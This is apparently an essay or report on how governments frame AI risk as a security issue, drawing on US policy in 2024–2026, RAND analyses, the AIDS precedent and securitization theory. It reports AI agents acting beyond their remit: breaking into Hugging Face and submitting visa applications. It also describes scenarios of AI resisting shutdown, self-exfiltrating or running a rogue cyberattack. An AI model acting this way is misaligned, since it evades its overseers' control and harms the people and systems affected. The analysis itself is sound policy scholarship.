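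The Pentagon replied that a company's contract terms shouldn't restrict the military's authority, according to The Straits Times' *Trump advisers meet Anthropic executive over AI safety*. Khlaaf and Myers West would presumably agree that companies shouldn't decide such things. They would have both sides defer to the testing standards that already govern weapons, but neither side was proposing that.

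### Ideology, lobbying or China?

Outside the military, the evidence that race talk caused deregulation is mixed. Biden's 2023 executive order required companies to tell the government about very large training runs and share safety test results. He made this binding through the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets presidents direct industry for national defence, so security powers produced one of the few mandatory federal rules on frontier AI. Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office. The 2024 Republican platform had promised to repeal it on the grounds that it hindered innovation and imposed "Radical Leftwing ideas", and that passage didn't mention China.

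In 2025 Republicans in Congress tried to stop states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. Senator Ted Cruz, who led the effort, argued that America had to beat China. That July the Senate voted 99–1 to drop the proposal. In securitization theory's terms, Cruz made a securitizing move and his audience, the Senate, rejected it, even though most senators worry about China.

Trump tried again by executive order in December 2025, saying the country was in a race with its adversaries and state laws were getting in the way. Lathrop GPM's *New Executive Order Signals Evolving Federal Approach to AI* (2026) describes the June 2026 order as building on that one. But Trump also raised an ideological objection, complaining that a Colorado law against algorithmic discrimination might force models to give false answers. Industry was working for the same result. The venture capital firm Andreessen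 Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, backed a political fund of more than $100 million to fight strict AI laws. Its first target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored a frontier safety bill.

The states passed laws anyway. California's SB 53 makes the largest developers publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks, which it defines as those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion in damage. These risks include models that help with weapons, carry out cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, or evade their developers' control. New York's law, which takes effect in January 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report a serious incident. Both laws are good examples of riskification, because legislators described conditions that could lead to a disaster, asked for lasting precautions and named no enemy.

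The history of Trump's June order shows how hard it is to separate the causes. He was due to sign a draft on May 21 but dropped it hours beforehand, saying that America was leading China and that he didn't want to "get in the way of that lead" (binarybreakaway, *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing*, 2026). BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) adds that he reportedly dropped it after David Sacks, a venture capitalist and his former AI czar, raised concerns. If both accounts are right, an investor's objection stopped the draft, and Trump gave the race with China as his public reason.

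BGR, a lobbying firm, calls the order Trump signed on June 2 a scaled-back version, while Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, calls the two versions nearly identical. Either way, Trump had rejected an order because of the race and then signed a similar one twelve days later. He opens the signed order, as published in the Federal Register, by crediting America's lead to its refusal to burden companies with regulation. Even so, Austin and Barsky (2026), in *Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence Expands Cybersecurity, Federal Oversight*, see the order as a notable shift from the administration's nearly hands-off approach. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the order as treating AI as both a strategic asset and a new means of attack, which helps explain why Trump could want more oversight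 and less regulation at once.

### A ban on two models

Ten days after signing the order, the government imposed a far stricter limit. According to Financial Express, it cited national security concerns and told Anthropic to suspend access to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals, including the company's own employees. Anthropic responded by turning off both models for all customers.

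Officials used export controls to withdraw a commercial model almost overnight. No state law gives officials that kind of power over a product already on sale. The case is hard to reconcile with the view that security framing always weakens rules. Because officials didn't need a vote in Congress or a public hearing, the measure also looks more like the exceptional action the Copenhagen School had in mind than anything else in American AI policy does.

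Another possible explanation is that the administration was retaliating against Anthropic. It had already expelled the company from the Pentagon's supply chain, and Trump had called it "radical left" and "woke". Winnerman, in *They Banned the One AI Lab That Told the Truth*, argues that the ban had nothing to do with safety. He notes that when cyber and intelligence agencies from the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand jointly warned about AI and hacking on June 22, they didn't blame any company.

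That comparison doesn't settle much. Agencies issuing a general warning would be unlikely to name a company, and officials could have been genuinely worried about these two models while also holding a grudge against their maker. The Straits Times reports that the Commerce Department disagreed with Anthropic about the models' security, separately from the Pentagon's dispute with the company over military use. A fairer test would be whether officials imposed the same limits on an equally capable model from a friendlier company.

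### A Manhattan Project without the project

In its November 2024 annual report, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended above all that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. The government would sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data centre companies, and the Pentagon would give their orders the highest priority rating, which lets a supplier fill them before other customers' orders. If Congress had agreed, a few companies would have become full national champions.

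The commission acted on security grounds, but it also had links to industry. Jacob Helberg, one of the commissioners who promoted the idea, was an adviser to the chief executive of Palantir, which sells AI software to the American military.

Congress has not created the programme, but it set up an AI steering committee in the 2026 defence act. AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* reproduces the provision. The deputy defence secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff lead the committee, and their first duty is to write a policy on how the Pentagon should evaluate and adopt AI.

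In November 2025 Trump launched the Genesis Mission, which directs the Energy Department and science agencies to use AI in research. He compared it with the Manhattan Project in urgency and ambition. *Tech industry met with White House to coordinate on Trump's science directives* (Long, 2025) reports that 24 technology companies attended its first official meeting, including Nvidia, Google and OpenAI. The government hasn't chosen a national champion, since it invited many companies, and the mission is less secret than the Manhattan Project was, since reporters could write about its meeting with industry.

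The AI Action Plan of July 2025 also offers evidence on both sides. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, signed it with Sacks and Marco Rubio, the acting national security adviser. They wrote that "the AI race is America's to win", in a passage that Chiang reproduces, and called the plan a "roadmap to victory". They wanted faster permits for data centres and less federal money for states with burdensome AI rules. But they also encouraged companies to release open models, which anyone can download and run. This helps small companies and foreigners, and a government guarding a secret project would not want it. They also recommended research on controlling AI systems, tests of frontier models for national security risks and better screening of orders for synthetic DNA.

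### Who got the money and the favours

The chipmaker Intel is the best American example of a national champion in the AI industry, because it was struggling to compete and officials wanted a domestic manufacturer of advanced chips. In August 2025 the American government took a stake of nearly 10% in the company, worth $8.9 billion. More than a third of the money came from a programme to make secure chips for the military, but most came from subsidies that Congress had approved in 2022, partly to create jobs.

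The Pentagon has backed several of the companies that build models. In July 2025 it gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. After its break with Anthropic, it made agreements with eight other companies, according to Financial Express: SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, Amazon Web Services, Oracle and Reflection.

Before that break, Hegseth had threatened either to use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to cooperate or to expel it as a national security risk. The two threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that the military needs Anthropic and the second that it should avoid the company. Officials seem to have cared more about having companies that would do what the military asked than about choosing the strongest one.

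Security framing explains part of this. A defence ministry that thought of AI as office software would probably have bought another product and avoided the fight. Ideology explains why the administration denounced the company in public. Nvidia's treatment is easier to explain by its chief executive's access to the president than by security. Jensen Huang still advises the president on AI, according to Khaleej Times' *Trump names national intelligence chief* (2026). The administration has also let Nvidia sell powerful chips to China, which would be odd if it saw them as equipment for an arms race.

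Other governments had national champions before security officials took much interest in AI. In 2017 China's science ministry assigned parts of the field to large companies, with driverless cars going to Baidu and smart cities to Alibaba. France has promoted Mistral largely to avoid depending on companies from the United States, an ally. Governments backed airlines and carmakers in much the same way for most of the twentieth century.

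### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on October 4, 2026, five days after AI executives signed a voluntary accord at the White House. He had said in September that he would model it on the Space Force, a branch of the armed services. Instead, he created a committee that reports to him and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to Fortune.

Four officials lead it: Clayton, the chairman; Andrew Ferguson, who heads the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. Mint's *From Jay Clayton to Andrew Ferguson* describes Ferguson as a lawyer, Michael as Uber's former chief business officer, and Kupor as a former managing partner at Andreessen Horowitz, which helped fund the campaign against state AI laws. None of the four built a career in intelligence, including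 Clayton, who now runs it. Vance, Hegseth and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent are also members.

Under its charter, the White House AI task force is to plan for "SI-enabled threats to our society, while preventing overregulation and regulatory capture", according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Arab News' *White House AI task force will prevent 'overregulation'*. (SI is Trump's abbreviation for super intelligence.) In October 2025, Sacks had accused Anthropic of seeking regulatory capture, in which companies bend rules to their own advantage. The charter also asks for ways to improve the government's response "under existing authorities", which suggests that Trump wasn't looking for new laws.

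Clayton's remark that "the risk of not being first is high" comes from the same report. He reasoned that coming second would increase both known and unknown risks, "particularly from our adversaries", and that being first would make it easier to deal with them. This resembles Aschenbrenner's case for a lead, except that Aschenbrenner wanted to use part of it to slow down. Clayton has ruled out a pause and hasn't said what he would do with a lead.

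Clayton's favourite comparisons, however, are from regulated industries. He told CNBC that the United States had promoted aviation and safety together, and that as a financial regulator he had promoted both investment and investor protection, according to Asianet Newsable's *Trump Names Jay Clayton AI Czar, Head Of 'Super Intelligence Force'*. Safety and growth do help each other in aviation, since few people would fly if airliners crashed often. But American aviation has had mandatory federal safety rules for a century, and the first airlines wanted them.

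The task force's 120 days end on February 1, 2027, if they are counted from Trump's announcement. Gold (2026), in *White House's AI task force gets to work*, says the period began when the members adopted the charter on October 15, so it would end on February 12.

### A spy chief as "cop on the beat"

The task force's first case involved no foreign adversary. Between May and August, AI agents that Anthropic was testing submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website, according to MeriTalk (2026), which cites the New York Times. Clayton and his colleagues warned all AI companies that they would not tolerate late notification or "a failure to take responsibility". In an October 17 interview, he said Americans "want to know the government is the cop on the beat" and that a company is responsible if its product hacks a website. He also said the task force was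 considering mandatory incident reporting.

Two days before that interview, the task force held its first official meeting and did not discuss any new laws or rules, according to a White House account reported by Stan (2026) in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*.

| Work | Who does it | Main danger it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Carrying out the accord | Clayton and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director | Shared hazards in the companies' own models |
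| Incident reporting system | Michael, at the Pentagon | Both, since it covers hacks and breaches as well as jailbreaks, which get a model to ignore its safety limits |
| Study of AI risk | The president's council of science advisers | Both, including biosecurity and control of models |
| Criminal cases and lawsuits | The Justice Department's own task force | Foreign states, criminals and other lawbreakers |

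The reporting system could affect secrecy the most. Companies would warn the government early about problems that they now often keep to themselves. But a defence official is in charge of the system, and the White House hasn't said whether the public would see any of the reports. Transport authorities publish their findings on plane crashes so that other airlines can avoid the same mistakes. A Pentagon office would have less reason to publish, and it might worry that a report would show adversaries how to attack a model.

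The mandatory version also faces a practical problem. In the same interview, Clayton said he wants to talk frankly with companies without delaying their work. Companies may be less frank with someone who calls himself a policeman, especially when his colleagues can prosecute them.

### The Justice Department joins in

The Justice Department created its task force in a memorandum of October 13 and announced it on November 5. According to National Law Review, the task force's duties include coordinating investigations, recommending priorities for prosecutors and writing guidance on how to judge a company's compliance measures. Its members include the FBI and the department's National Security Division.

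If the task force asks, prosecutors must notify it before they open or settle an AI case, but they don't seem to need its permission. Lawyers writing in the National Law Review think this could still slow investigations and give defence lawyers another office to approach, even though the task force sounds like a step towards tougher enforcement.

The new body also absorbs a task force that Trump ordered in December 2025 to challenge state AI laws in court, and that the attorney general announced the next month. The department's main office for AI crime will therefore also try to remove some of the rules that AI companies have to follow. It will also advise on laws that promote innovation "without burdensome regulation". Trump ordered the task force as part of a fight with the states over regulation, well before an intelligence chief had any role in AI policy, so the effort to overturn state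 laws did not result from Clayton's appointment.

### Who will write the risk report?

The people studying the risks may matter more than Clayton, though they have attracted less attention. The science council will examine cybersecurity, biosecurity and whether companies can control their models. Asianet Newsable's *Corporate, State Espionage Are 'Realities' Of The AI Race* reports that the council will draw on Nobel laureates and that Sacks leads it. Sacks is the adviser whose concerns reportedly stopped the May order.

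*America's tech titans join White House science council to shape AI strategy* (2026) describes close ties between Trump and several of the council's members. The investor Marc Andreessen, Kupor's former boss, gave money to groups that support the president, and Huang helped pay for the new White House ballroom. Presidents of both parties have put executives on this council, and Barack Obama's members included Eric Schmidt of Google. Executives also know things about AI that officials don't. But it is awkward for people who make money from AI products to study whether companies can control those products.

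*US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar* (DiMolfetta, 2026) emphasizes that an intelligence director would now lead discussions of domestic technology and economic policy. Yet the main assessment of AI's dangers went to a science council led by a venture capitalist, and no one has announced that intelligence analysts will write any of it. If the assessment plays down the risk of losing control of a model, its authors' investments would be a likelier explanation than an analyst's habit of looking for enemies.

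In September Trump called fears about AI risk "a hoax". Bessent said that warnings of existential risk were alarmist and that the laboratories should take responsibility, according to The Straits Times' *US AI task force, led by Jay Clayton*. Both men treat the race with China as a security issue but speak of AI itself as close to harmless, so their reluctance to regulate is poor evidence of what happens when a government takes AI risk seriously as a security issue.

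### Why the safety duties appeared

On December 3 officials from the task force met SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on dates for carrying out the accord. Anthropic attended although the Pentagon had blacklisted it. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that each company agreed that by December 31 it would form an internal team and hire an outside auditor to monitor the safety of its models. By then each should also announce a process for checking that its models don't get into computer systems in unexpected ways. Minimum standards for these controls are due by January 31, 2027, and the companies will aim to have an independent board committee review their compliance by then.

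These duties are about shared hazards. An auditor who checks whether a model has got into someone else's network is looking for a product fault, whoever built the model. Officials can also use a security assessment to calm people as well as to alarm them. At the same meeting, the officials and companies repeated a government assessment that recent AI discoveries affecting cryptography posed no "immediate and widespread threat".

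The accord is voluntary, so a company that misses a date will not have broken the law. But Trump would have had no reason to ask for auditors if he cared only about the race. He most likely asked because the run of accidents that began in July, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, made it politically hard to do nothing. Khaleej Times reports that voters were pressing members of Congress to slow AI down, and The Straits Times reports that Lutnick was eager to counter bad news about the technology before November's midterm elections.

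An election can't be the whole explanation, because the task force set its most specific deadlines a month after Americans had voted.

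## What do catastrophic risks gain from the attention of security agencies?

Someone can dislike almost everything the US government has done about AI since 2024 and still want security agencies involved, because they have money, secret information and regular access to the president. The civilian bodies that study AI accidents have little of any of these. Whether the agencies' involvement helps with catastrophic risks depends on what they contribute, and on whether they still contribute it when no adversary is causing the danger.

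### RAND's five problems

RAND, an American research organization that began by advising the Air Force, has made one of the fullest arguments for involving security agencies. Mitre (2025), in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, told a Senate subcommittee that nobody knows when AGI will arrive or what will follow, but that security officials should plan for it anyway because the consequences could be so large. He asked what the government would do if a laboratory announced a model that could do the work of a million top programmers.

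| Mitre's problem | What could happen | Is there an enemy? |
|---|---|---|
| Wonder weapons | A cyberattack leaves the victim unable to retaliate | Yes, a rival state |
| Systemic shifts | Armies that adopt AI well gain on those that don't | Yes, a rival state |
| Empowered non-experts | An AI system coaches an amateur in making a weapon | Yes, but one that most states share |
| Artificial entities | An AI system acts on its own and resists being turned off | No, unless the system itself counts |
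| Instability | Countries misjudge each other and arm or attack | Each side thinks so |

Mitre treats loss of control as a separate risk, though critics expect security officials to overlook it. He also said that adopting a technology well has mattered more in military history than inventing it first, which is a security argument against rushing.

Mitre's audience could still focus on some of the problems more than others. The Washington Times (2025) led its story on his testimony with "wonder weapons", the problem that sounds most like an arms race. Mitre has also warned that progress on one problem can make another worse, according to NSI's *Artificial General Intelligence’s Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025), a summary of one of his talks. For example, a country that hurries to get a wonder weapon first has less time to make sure it can control its own systems.

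### What the agencies can offer

The most obvious benefit is priority. Intelligence chiefs regularly brief presidents and prime ministers, while the head of a standards institute rarely gets the chance. In October 2023, a week before the Bletchley summit, the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, published his government's analysis of AI risks, including an assessment by the intelligence agencies. In a speech announcing the AI Safety Institute, he warned that AI could make it easier to build chemical and biological weapons and that, in the most unlikely but extreme cases, humanity could lose control of it completely. The assessment let him raise a strange-sounding danger with the agencies' authority behind him, though it can't have put AI on his agenda, because he had announced the summit in June.

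The benefit advocates mention most is money. In 2024 Congress gave the US AI Safety Institute up to $10 million, while the national intelligence budget was more than $70 billion. A thousandth of that budget, spent on AI accidents, would be seven times what the institute had. Some security staff have already moved into the field. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells point to the Department of Homeland Security's office for countering weapons of mass destruction and its agency for protecting civilian networks. But a security mission doesn't guarantee a budget, and the network agency lost about a third of its staff in 2025.

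Legal access matters most where the relevant facts are secret. A tester has to know nuclear weapon designs to tell whether a chatbot gives them away, and American law restricts those designs to people with clearance. Anthropic therefore couldn't check its own models properly without the government's help. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains American warheads, began testing them for this in 2024. The two then built a filter to flag worrying conversations about nuclear technology, which Anthropic reported was 96% accurate in early tests.

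The argument that security agencies should be the ones to see companies' secrets is weaker. Under Executive Order 14409, developers share their models voluntarily, so the NSA sees only what they choose to show it. Legislators could require more disclosure without involving intelligence agencies. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells note that drug companies and aircraft makers routinely give test results to civilian regulators, and they think AI developers could do the same under normal politics.

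Intelligence analysts are also used to judging dangers on thin evidence. American analysts have a fixed scale on which "likely" means a 55–80% chance and "very unlikely" means 5–20%. In *Accuracy of Forecasts in Strategic Intelligence* (2014), David Mandel and Alan Barnes checked 1,514 forecasts by Canadian intelligence analysts and found that the analysts were good at telling what would happen from what wouldn't, and erred mainly by being underconfident. In January 2024, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, part of GCHQ, used this kind of scale to judge that AI would "almost certainly" make cyberattacks more frequent and more damaging within two years.

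This skill could be valuable in the years before AGI. In her collection with colleagues, Sarah Kreps argues that the greatest danger may come from a long period in which states have to guess what their rivals' AI can do. But the Canadian analysts were forecasting political and military events, which have many precedents, and there is no record of past losses of control over powerful AI on which to base a forecast.

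Analysts' formulas also need some repair before they fit an accident. Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026), which draws on workshops with more than 300 people, applies a standard one to AI:

risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence

Threat covers actors, their intentions and their capabilities, while vulnerability covers weaknesses in machines and institutions. This improves on Singer's formula of capability and intent by drawing attention to weak oversight, but it still multiplies its terms and so misses accidents in the same way. The Federation's answer is that the line between threat and vulnerability can blur, since poor oversight could let an AI system become a threat itself. An analyst could also count accidents separately:

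risk = (threat × vulnerability × consequence) + (chance of an accident × its consequence)

The second version has the advantage that nobody needs to decide whether a machine has intentions.

Security agencies can probably contribute most by protecting model weights from theft. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and a thief who copies them can remove the model's safety limits and run it without paying to train it. A company's security team may keep out ordinary criminals, but not a determined foreign intelligence service. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a RAND report by Sella Nevo and colleagues, identified 38 ways to steal weights and concluded that stopping the most capable states would take years of work and help from national security agencies. American investigators already pursue related thefts. In March 2024, prosecutors charged a Google engineer, Linwei Ding, with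 taking more than 500 confidential files, which described the chips and software in Google's AI data centres rather than a trained model.

The last benefit is credibility with officials who distrust safety advocates. When Howard Lutnick dropped "safety" from the name of the American institute, he kept its testing work and told its staff to concentrate on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. Security language probably helped the institute survive under an administration that disliked talk of safety. The drawback is that Lutnick's examples didn't include loss of control.

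Convincing a military audience that the danger is real doesn't determine how it will respond. *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, an article in a Marine Corps University journal, accepts that superintelligence could be an existential danger even to the country that builds it, but still calls on the "Free World" to win the race. RAND's credibility could also suffer because its centre on AGI takes money from Open Philanthropy and Jaan Tallinn, who have funded AI safety work for years. RAND says donors have no influence on its findings, but a suspicious official may well doubt that.

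### When self-protection helps everyone else

A government that cares only about its own citizens can still make foreigners safer. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells call this a positive linkage between national securitization and macrosecuritization. Suppose American officials fear that terrorists will use AI to design a virus. To protect Americans, they might make AI developers limit what their models can do in biology, and make companies that sell synthetic DNA check their orders more carefully. If these measures stopped terrorists from building the virus, they would also protect people in other countries where it could have spread.

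The two researchers make the same argument about stolen weights. Washington may want laboratories to guard their models only to stop China from copying them, but the same security measures also keep out criminals and terrorists. A government can also act alone much sooner than it can negotiate a treaty. They think national action could be a first step towards cooperation, as it was with biological weapons, which some states gave up for their own reasons before negotiating the 1972 convention. That precedent is only partly encouraging, because the Soviet Union secretly expanded its biological weapons programme after signing.

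Linkage is most likely to be positive when the enemy is a non-state group. James Fearon, in Kreps and colleagues' collection, thinks AGI could help small groups obtain weapons of mass destruction. The United States and China would both want to prevent that, despite their rivalry.

National self-interest, however, justifies only some of the spending that would benefit the world. If a safeguard would prevent $100 billion of expected harm worldwide, a quarter of it in the United States, a government that counts only American losses would pay up to $25 billion for it. If the safeguard costs $40 billion, it is worth buying for the world as a whole but not for the United States alone. Security officials can persuade a president to take the $25 billion in American losses seriously, but getting anyone to pay the rest of the cost requires an agreement with other countries.

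Linking catastrophic AI risk to national security becomes harmful when governments see each other as the danger. They may then turn AI into a weapon, spend more on the race and take less care. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells add that a country might bomb a rival's data centres to stop it from gaining a lead that nobody could overcome.

A good way to tell the two apart is to ask whether a government would be pleased if its rival did the same thing. The United States would be glad if China checked orders for synthetic DNA, because that would protect Americans too, but not if China doubled its spending on military AI. Protecting model weights falls in between. American officials would like Chinese laboratories to keep dangerous models away from terrorists, but they would presumably also like American spies to be able to get into those laboratories.

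Protecting the weights of American models also does less for the rest of the world than it first appears to, because DeepSeek and several other Chinese developers publish theirs, and terrorists can download them. Protection limits the spread of only those abilities that open models don't have yet.

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells conclude that the effects of securitization depend less on who needs protecting than on how officials describe the threat and which measures they choose. This is hard to reconcile with Sears, on whom they also rely, because he thought the choice between protecting the nation and protecting humanity was decisive. They are right about individual measures, since a DNA check works equally well whatever the motive behind it. But a government that thinks mainly about its rival will probably choose different measures from one that thinks mainly about protecting humanity.

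### What AIDS gained from the Security Council

AIDS is a useful precedent because it was treated as a security issue even though a virus has no intentions. In January 2000, US Vice President Al Gore chaired the UN Security Council's first meeting on a health issue. That month, American intelligence agencies published an estimate of how infectious diseases would affect US security. In July, the Council adopted resolution 1308, which said that HIV/AIDS, if unchecked, "may pose a risk to stability and security".

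The resolution was milder than its reputation suggests. It dealt mostly with peacekeepers, who might catch the virus or spread it, and it encouraged governments to train them in prevention and offer them voluntary, confidential testing. It included no funding or exceptional measures. Its use of the word "risk" also suggests riskification more than securitization. Many scholars nevertheless treat it as the moment when AIDS became a security issue, although UN bodies never came to discuss the disease mainly in those terms.

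In *Should HIV/AIDS be securitized?* (2006), Stefan Elbe, a scholar of international relations, saw a dilemma in calling HIV/AIDS a security threat. He accepted that it could bring the disease more attention and money, but thought it could also move the response from civil society to military and intelligence bodies with the power to override the civil liberties of people living with HIV. Governments might treat soldiers and elites first because the state's security depended on them. Help for poor countries might come to depend on the donor's national interest. And calling the disease an overwhelming threat could undo years of work to persuade people to see someone with HIV as an ordinary neighbour.

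By the UN's count, spending on AIDS in poorer countries rose from about $1.6 billion in 2001 to $8.3 billion in 2005. The largest new programme was PEPFAR, which President George W. Bush announced in January 2003 with a promise of $15 billion over five years. It is a separate question whether describing AIDS as a security threat contributed much to this increase.

Bush's speech is evidence against the idea that treating AIDS as a security threat led to his plan. He called the plan "a work of mercy" and pointed out that the price of treatment had fallen from $12,000 a year to under $300. In the same speech he argued for confronting Iraq over its weapons, so he knew how to present something as a threat to Americans, but he mostly chose not to with AIDS. Evangelical Christians and AIDS activists had also been pressing for action, and they would have done so without the Security Council.

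Where PEPFAR's money went is also evidence against a security motive. In 2002 American intelligence agencies published an assessment of the next wave of HIV/AIDS in five countries that mattered to US interests: Nigeria, Ethiopia, Russia, India and China. Only Nigeria and Ethiopia were among the 15 countries on which PEPFAR first concentrated. Most of the other 13 were poor African countries with very high infection rates, which is roughly what one would expect if Bush meant what he said about mercy.

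An earlier intelligence warning hadn't been enough. In 1991 American analysts predicted 45 million HIV infections by 2000, and according to a Washington Post investigation, senior officials showed little interest. But drugs that worked well didn't arrive until the mid-1990s and were too expensive for most Africans for years afterward, so a president who took the warning seriously in 1991 would have had far fewer good treatments to buy. The meetings of 2000 may still have been one of several causes of the later response, by making AIDS a respectable subject for foreign ministers and generals.

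Few of Elbe's fears came true on a large scale, at least in PEPFAR, where health and development agencies did most of the work. AIDS was only lightly securitized, so the precedent is limited evidence about the benefits or costs of securitization. But it suggests that security bodies can give a danger their attention without taking over the response.

### Whom did security talk mobilize in China?

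China is a closer test, because its leaders have talked about AI itself in terms of security. Zeng (2021), in *Securitization of Artificial Intelligence in China*, argues that the central government made AI a security matter to mobilize local governments, companies, intellectuals and the public. Officials could draw on old anxieties about technological backwardness and on the Communist Party's concern about staying in power, and growing tension with other great powers made the message more convincing.

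The language seems to have mobilized people, but mostly to develop AI. Beijing published its national plan in 2017, and the Carnegie Endowment (2025) calls the years from then until early 2020 the "Go-Go Era" of Chinese AI policy. Zeng's main worry about securitization is also economic. He thinks it could push China towards an inward-looking techno-nationalism that would damage its AI industry and its hopes of leading the field.

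Even the mobilization may have less to do with security than it appears to. *China's Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (Zeng, 2020) describes China's AI plans as driven mainly by a struggle for resources among domestic groups with economic motives. A city official who wants a subsidy for an AI industrial park has good reason to repeat what Beijing says about national security, but he might have wanted the park just as much if Beijing had talked about jobs instead.

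Security concerns led China to regulate generative AI after the release of ChatGPT. *ChatGPT as a security threat* (Zeng, 2025) finds that Chinese leaders feared both falling behind the United States and losing ideological control at home, so they regulated the technology to preserve domestic stability while pushing ahead with their own models. Under rules that took effect in August 2023, chatbots open to the public must follow "core socialist values", and those able to influence public opinion need a security assessment. These rules guard against chatbots that criticize the Party, which is a different problem from a model that evades its developers' control. Chinese uses one word, *anquan*, for both "safety" and "security", so an official who promises AI *anquan* could mean either.

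Work on catastrophic risks developed differently. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) study the China AI Safety and Development Association, which appeared in 2025 as China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes abroad. Prominent Chinese AI experts, some of whom had discussed these risks with foreign scientists for years, did much to create it. This case suggests that security talk gets people to work on whatever their leaders most fear, and Chinese leaders had feared weakness and unrest more than accidents.

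### Does the attention carry over when there is no enemy?

RAND has come close to testing this directly. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four exercises in which players acted as the president's most senior security advisers. In the scenario, a huge cyberattack had taken over vehicles, drones and power and water systems, killing 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knew who was behind it. A week later in the game, the players learned that no state was responsible. AI agents outside anyone's control had carried out the attack and were spreading through networks around the world.

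The players' advice depended almost entirely on whom they blamed. If China had launched the attack, they considered it an act of war and wanted to move forces to prevent a Chinese attack elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted to cooperate quickly with China to lock down networks before the agents spread further. They didn't think the United States could do both.

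This is encouraging, because people playing security officials were quite willing to work with a rival once they knew it wasn't to blame. But this was a game, and only 17 of the 50 players were current or former government officials, according to the published breakdown. The rest were analysts from RAND and elsewhere, who may find it easier to recommend cooperation than a real cabinet would.

Some of the agencies' skills would carry over easily. Smith and colleagues point out that a rogue AI would act through computer networks, at least at first, so people who defend networks against China would be useful against it too. The players found several steps worth taking no matter who was responsible, including strengthening defences for power and water systems and isolating data centres that might be compromised. Protection against theft may also help, since a model trying to copy itself out of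 a laboratory would meet some of the same barriers as a spy.

The players wanted to know what the AI was trying to do and whether they could communicate with it. Studying the Chinese army doesn't prepare an analyst to answer those questions, and the players noted that most of the people able to analyse such a system work for AI companies. Getting better at catching spies also gives an agency little expertise in preventing accidents. That requires research on how to keep models under control, and somebody has to decide to pay for it. Ken McCallum's speech showed that a security chief can raise such a danger, and the Pentagon's planned system for reporting AI incidents might bring more of them to officials' attention, but neither commits anyone to fund the research.

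Britain is the best example of resources being redirected from competition with rivals to shared risks. In April 2023 ministers promised £100 million for a taskforce on large AI models, partly to keep the country competitive. Within months its leaders, whose advisers included the director of GCHQ, had turned it mainly towards safety, and it became the AI Safety Institute. They could do this because the taskforce was new and its chairman, Ian Hogarth, was already worried about superintelligence. The change would be much harder for an established agency whose staff have spent their careers watching rivals.

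Secrecy can also keep attention from turning into cooperation. In a model of the race to AGI published by RAND, countries have reason to speed up until they can coordinate on the basis of common knowledge of the dangers. Common knowledge means that each side knows about the danger, knows that the other side knows, and so on. A classified briefing could convince an American president that a certain kind of AI was too dangerous to build, but China's leaders wouldn't know he was convinced, and he couldn't be sure what their analysts had told them.

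Working out who was responsible was easier in the exercises than it would be in a real crisis. The players learned the answer for certain after a week. Real investigators might need months, and a president might have to decide on the first day whether to send ships towards Taiwan or call Beijing for help. If the president's analysts had spent years studying what China could do to American networks and very little time on what an escaped model could do, they would probably suspect China first.

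## When is a security framing justified, and how can an assessment avoid feeding rivalry?

Security agencies can bring money and attention to AI risk, but analysts who have spent their careers looking for enemies may blame one for an accident. Scholars disagree about whether the benefits ever justify that risk. Ole Wæver, who introduced the term "securitization", thinks governments should usually avoid treating issues as security matters. Rita Floyd, a security scholar at the University of Birmingham, thinks governments are sometimes justified in taking emergency measures, and she has set out conditions for when they are.

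### Less security, more politics

In *Securitization and Desecuritization* (1995), Wæver wanted "less security, more politics", whereas most people assume that more security is better. He took this view because a country with "security" still faces a danger, even if it has some defence against it, while in a country without the danger the subject never comes up.

One of Wæver's examples was détente in Europe. Communist governments could call almost any contact with the West a threat to the state, and then suppress it. Willy Brandt, the West German chancellor, tried to take away that excuse by reassuring them first, so that they might come to treat travel, trade and even arguments about human rights as ordinary politics. Wæver claimed only that this had arguably softened the regimes, not that it brought them down in 1989.

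Wæver's discussion of the environment is closer to AI. By about 1990, politicians had begun calling environmental damage a security threat, partly to get people to act. He collected several objections to this. Security has traditionally been about one state trying to impose its will on another, but few people damage the environment on purpose. Calling the damage a security threat also invites the central state to take charge and encourages people to look for the danger abroad, so a country may overlook its own contribution. He was drawn to Barry Buzan's alternative of making producers and consumers count the damage as a cost.

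These objections apply well to AI accidents. An official who thinks of AI as a foreign threat will look at laboratories in Beijing before laboratories in San Francisco. A law that makes a careless American company pay for the harm it causes might change its behaviour more than intelligence on China would.

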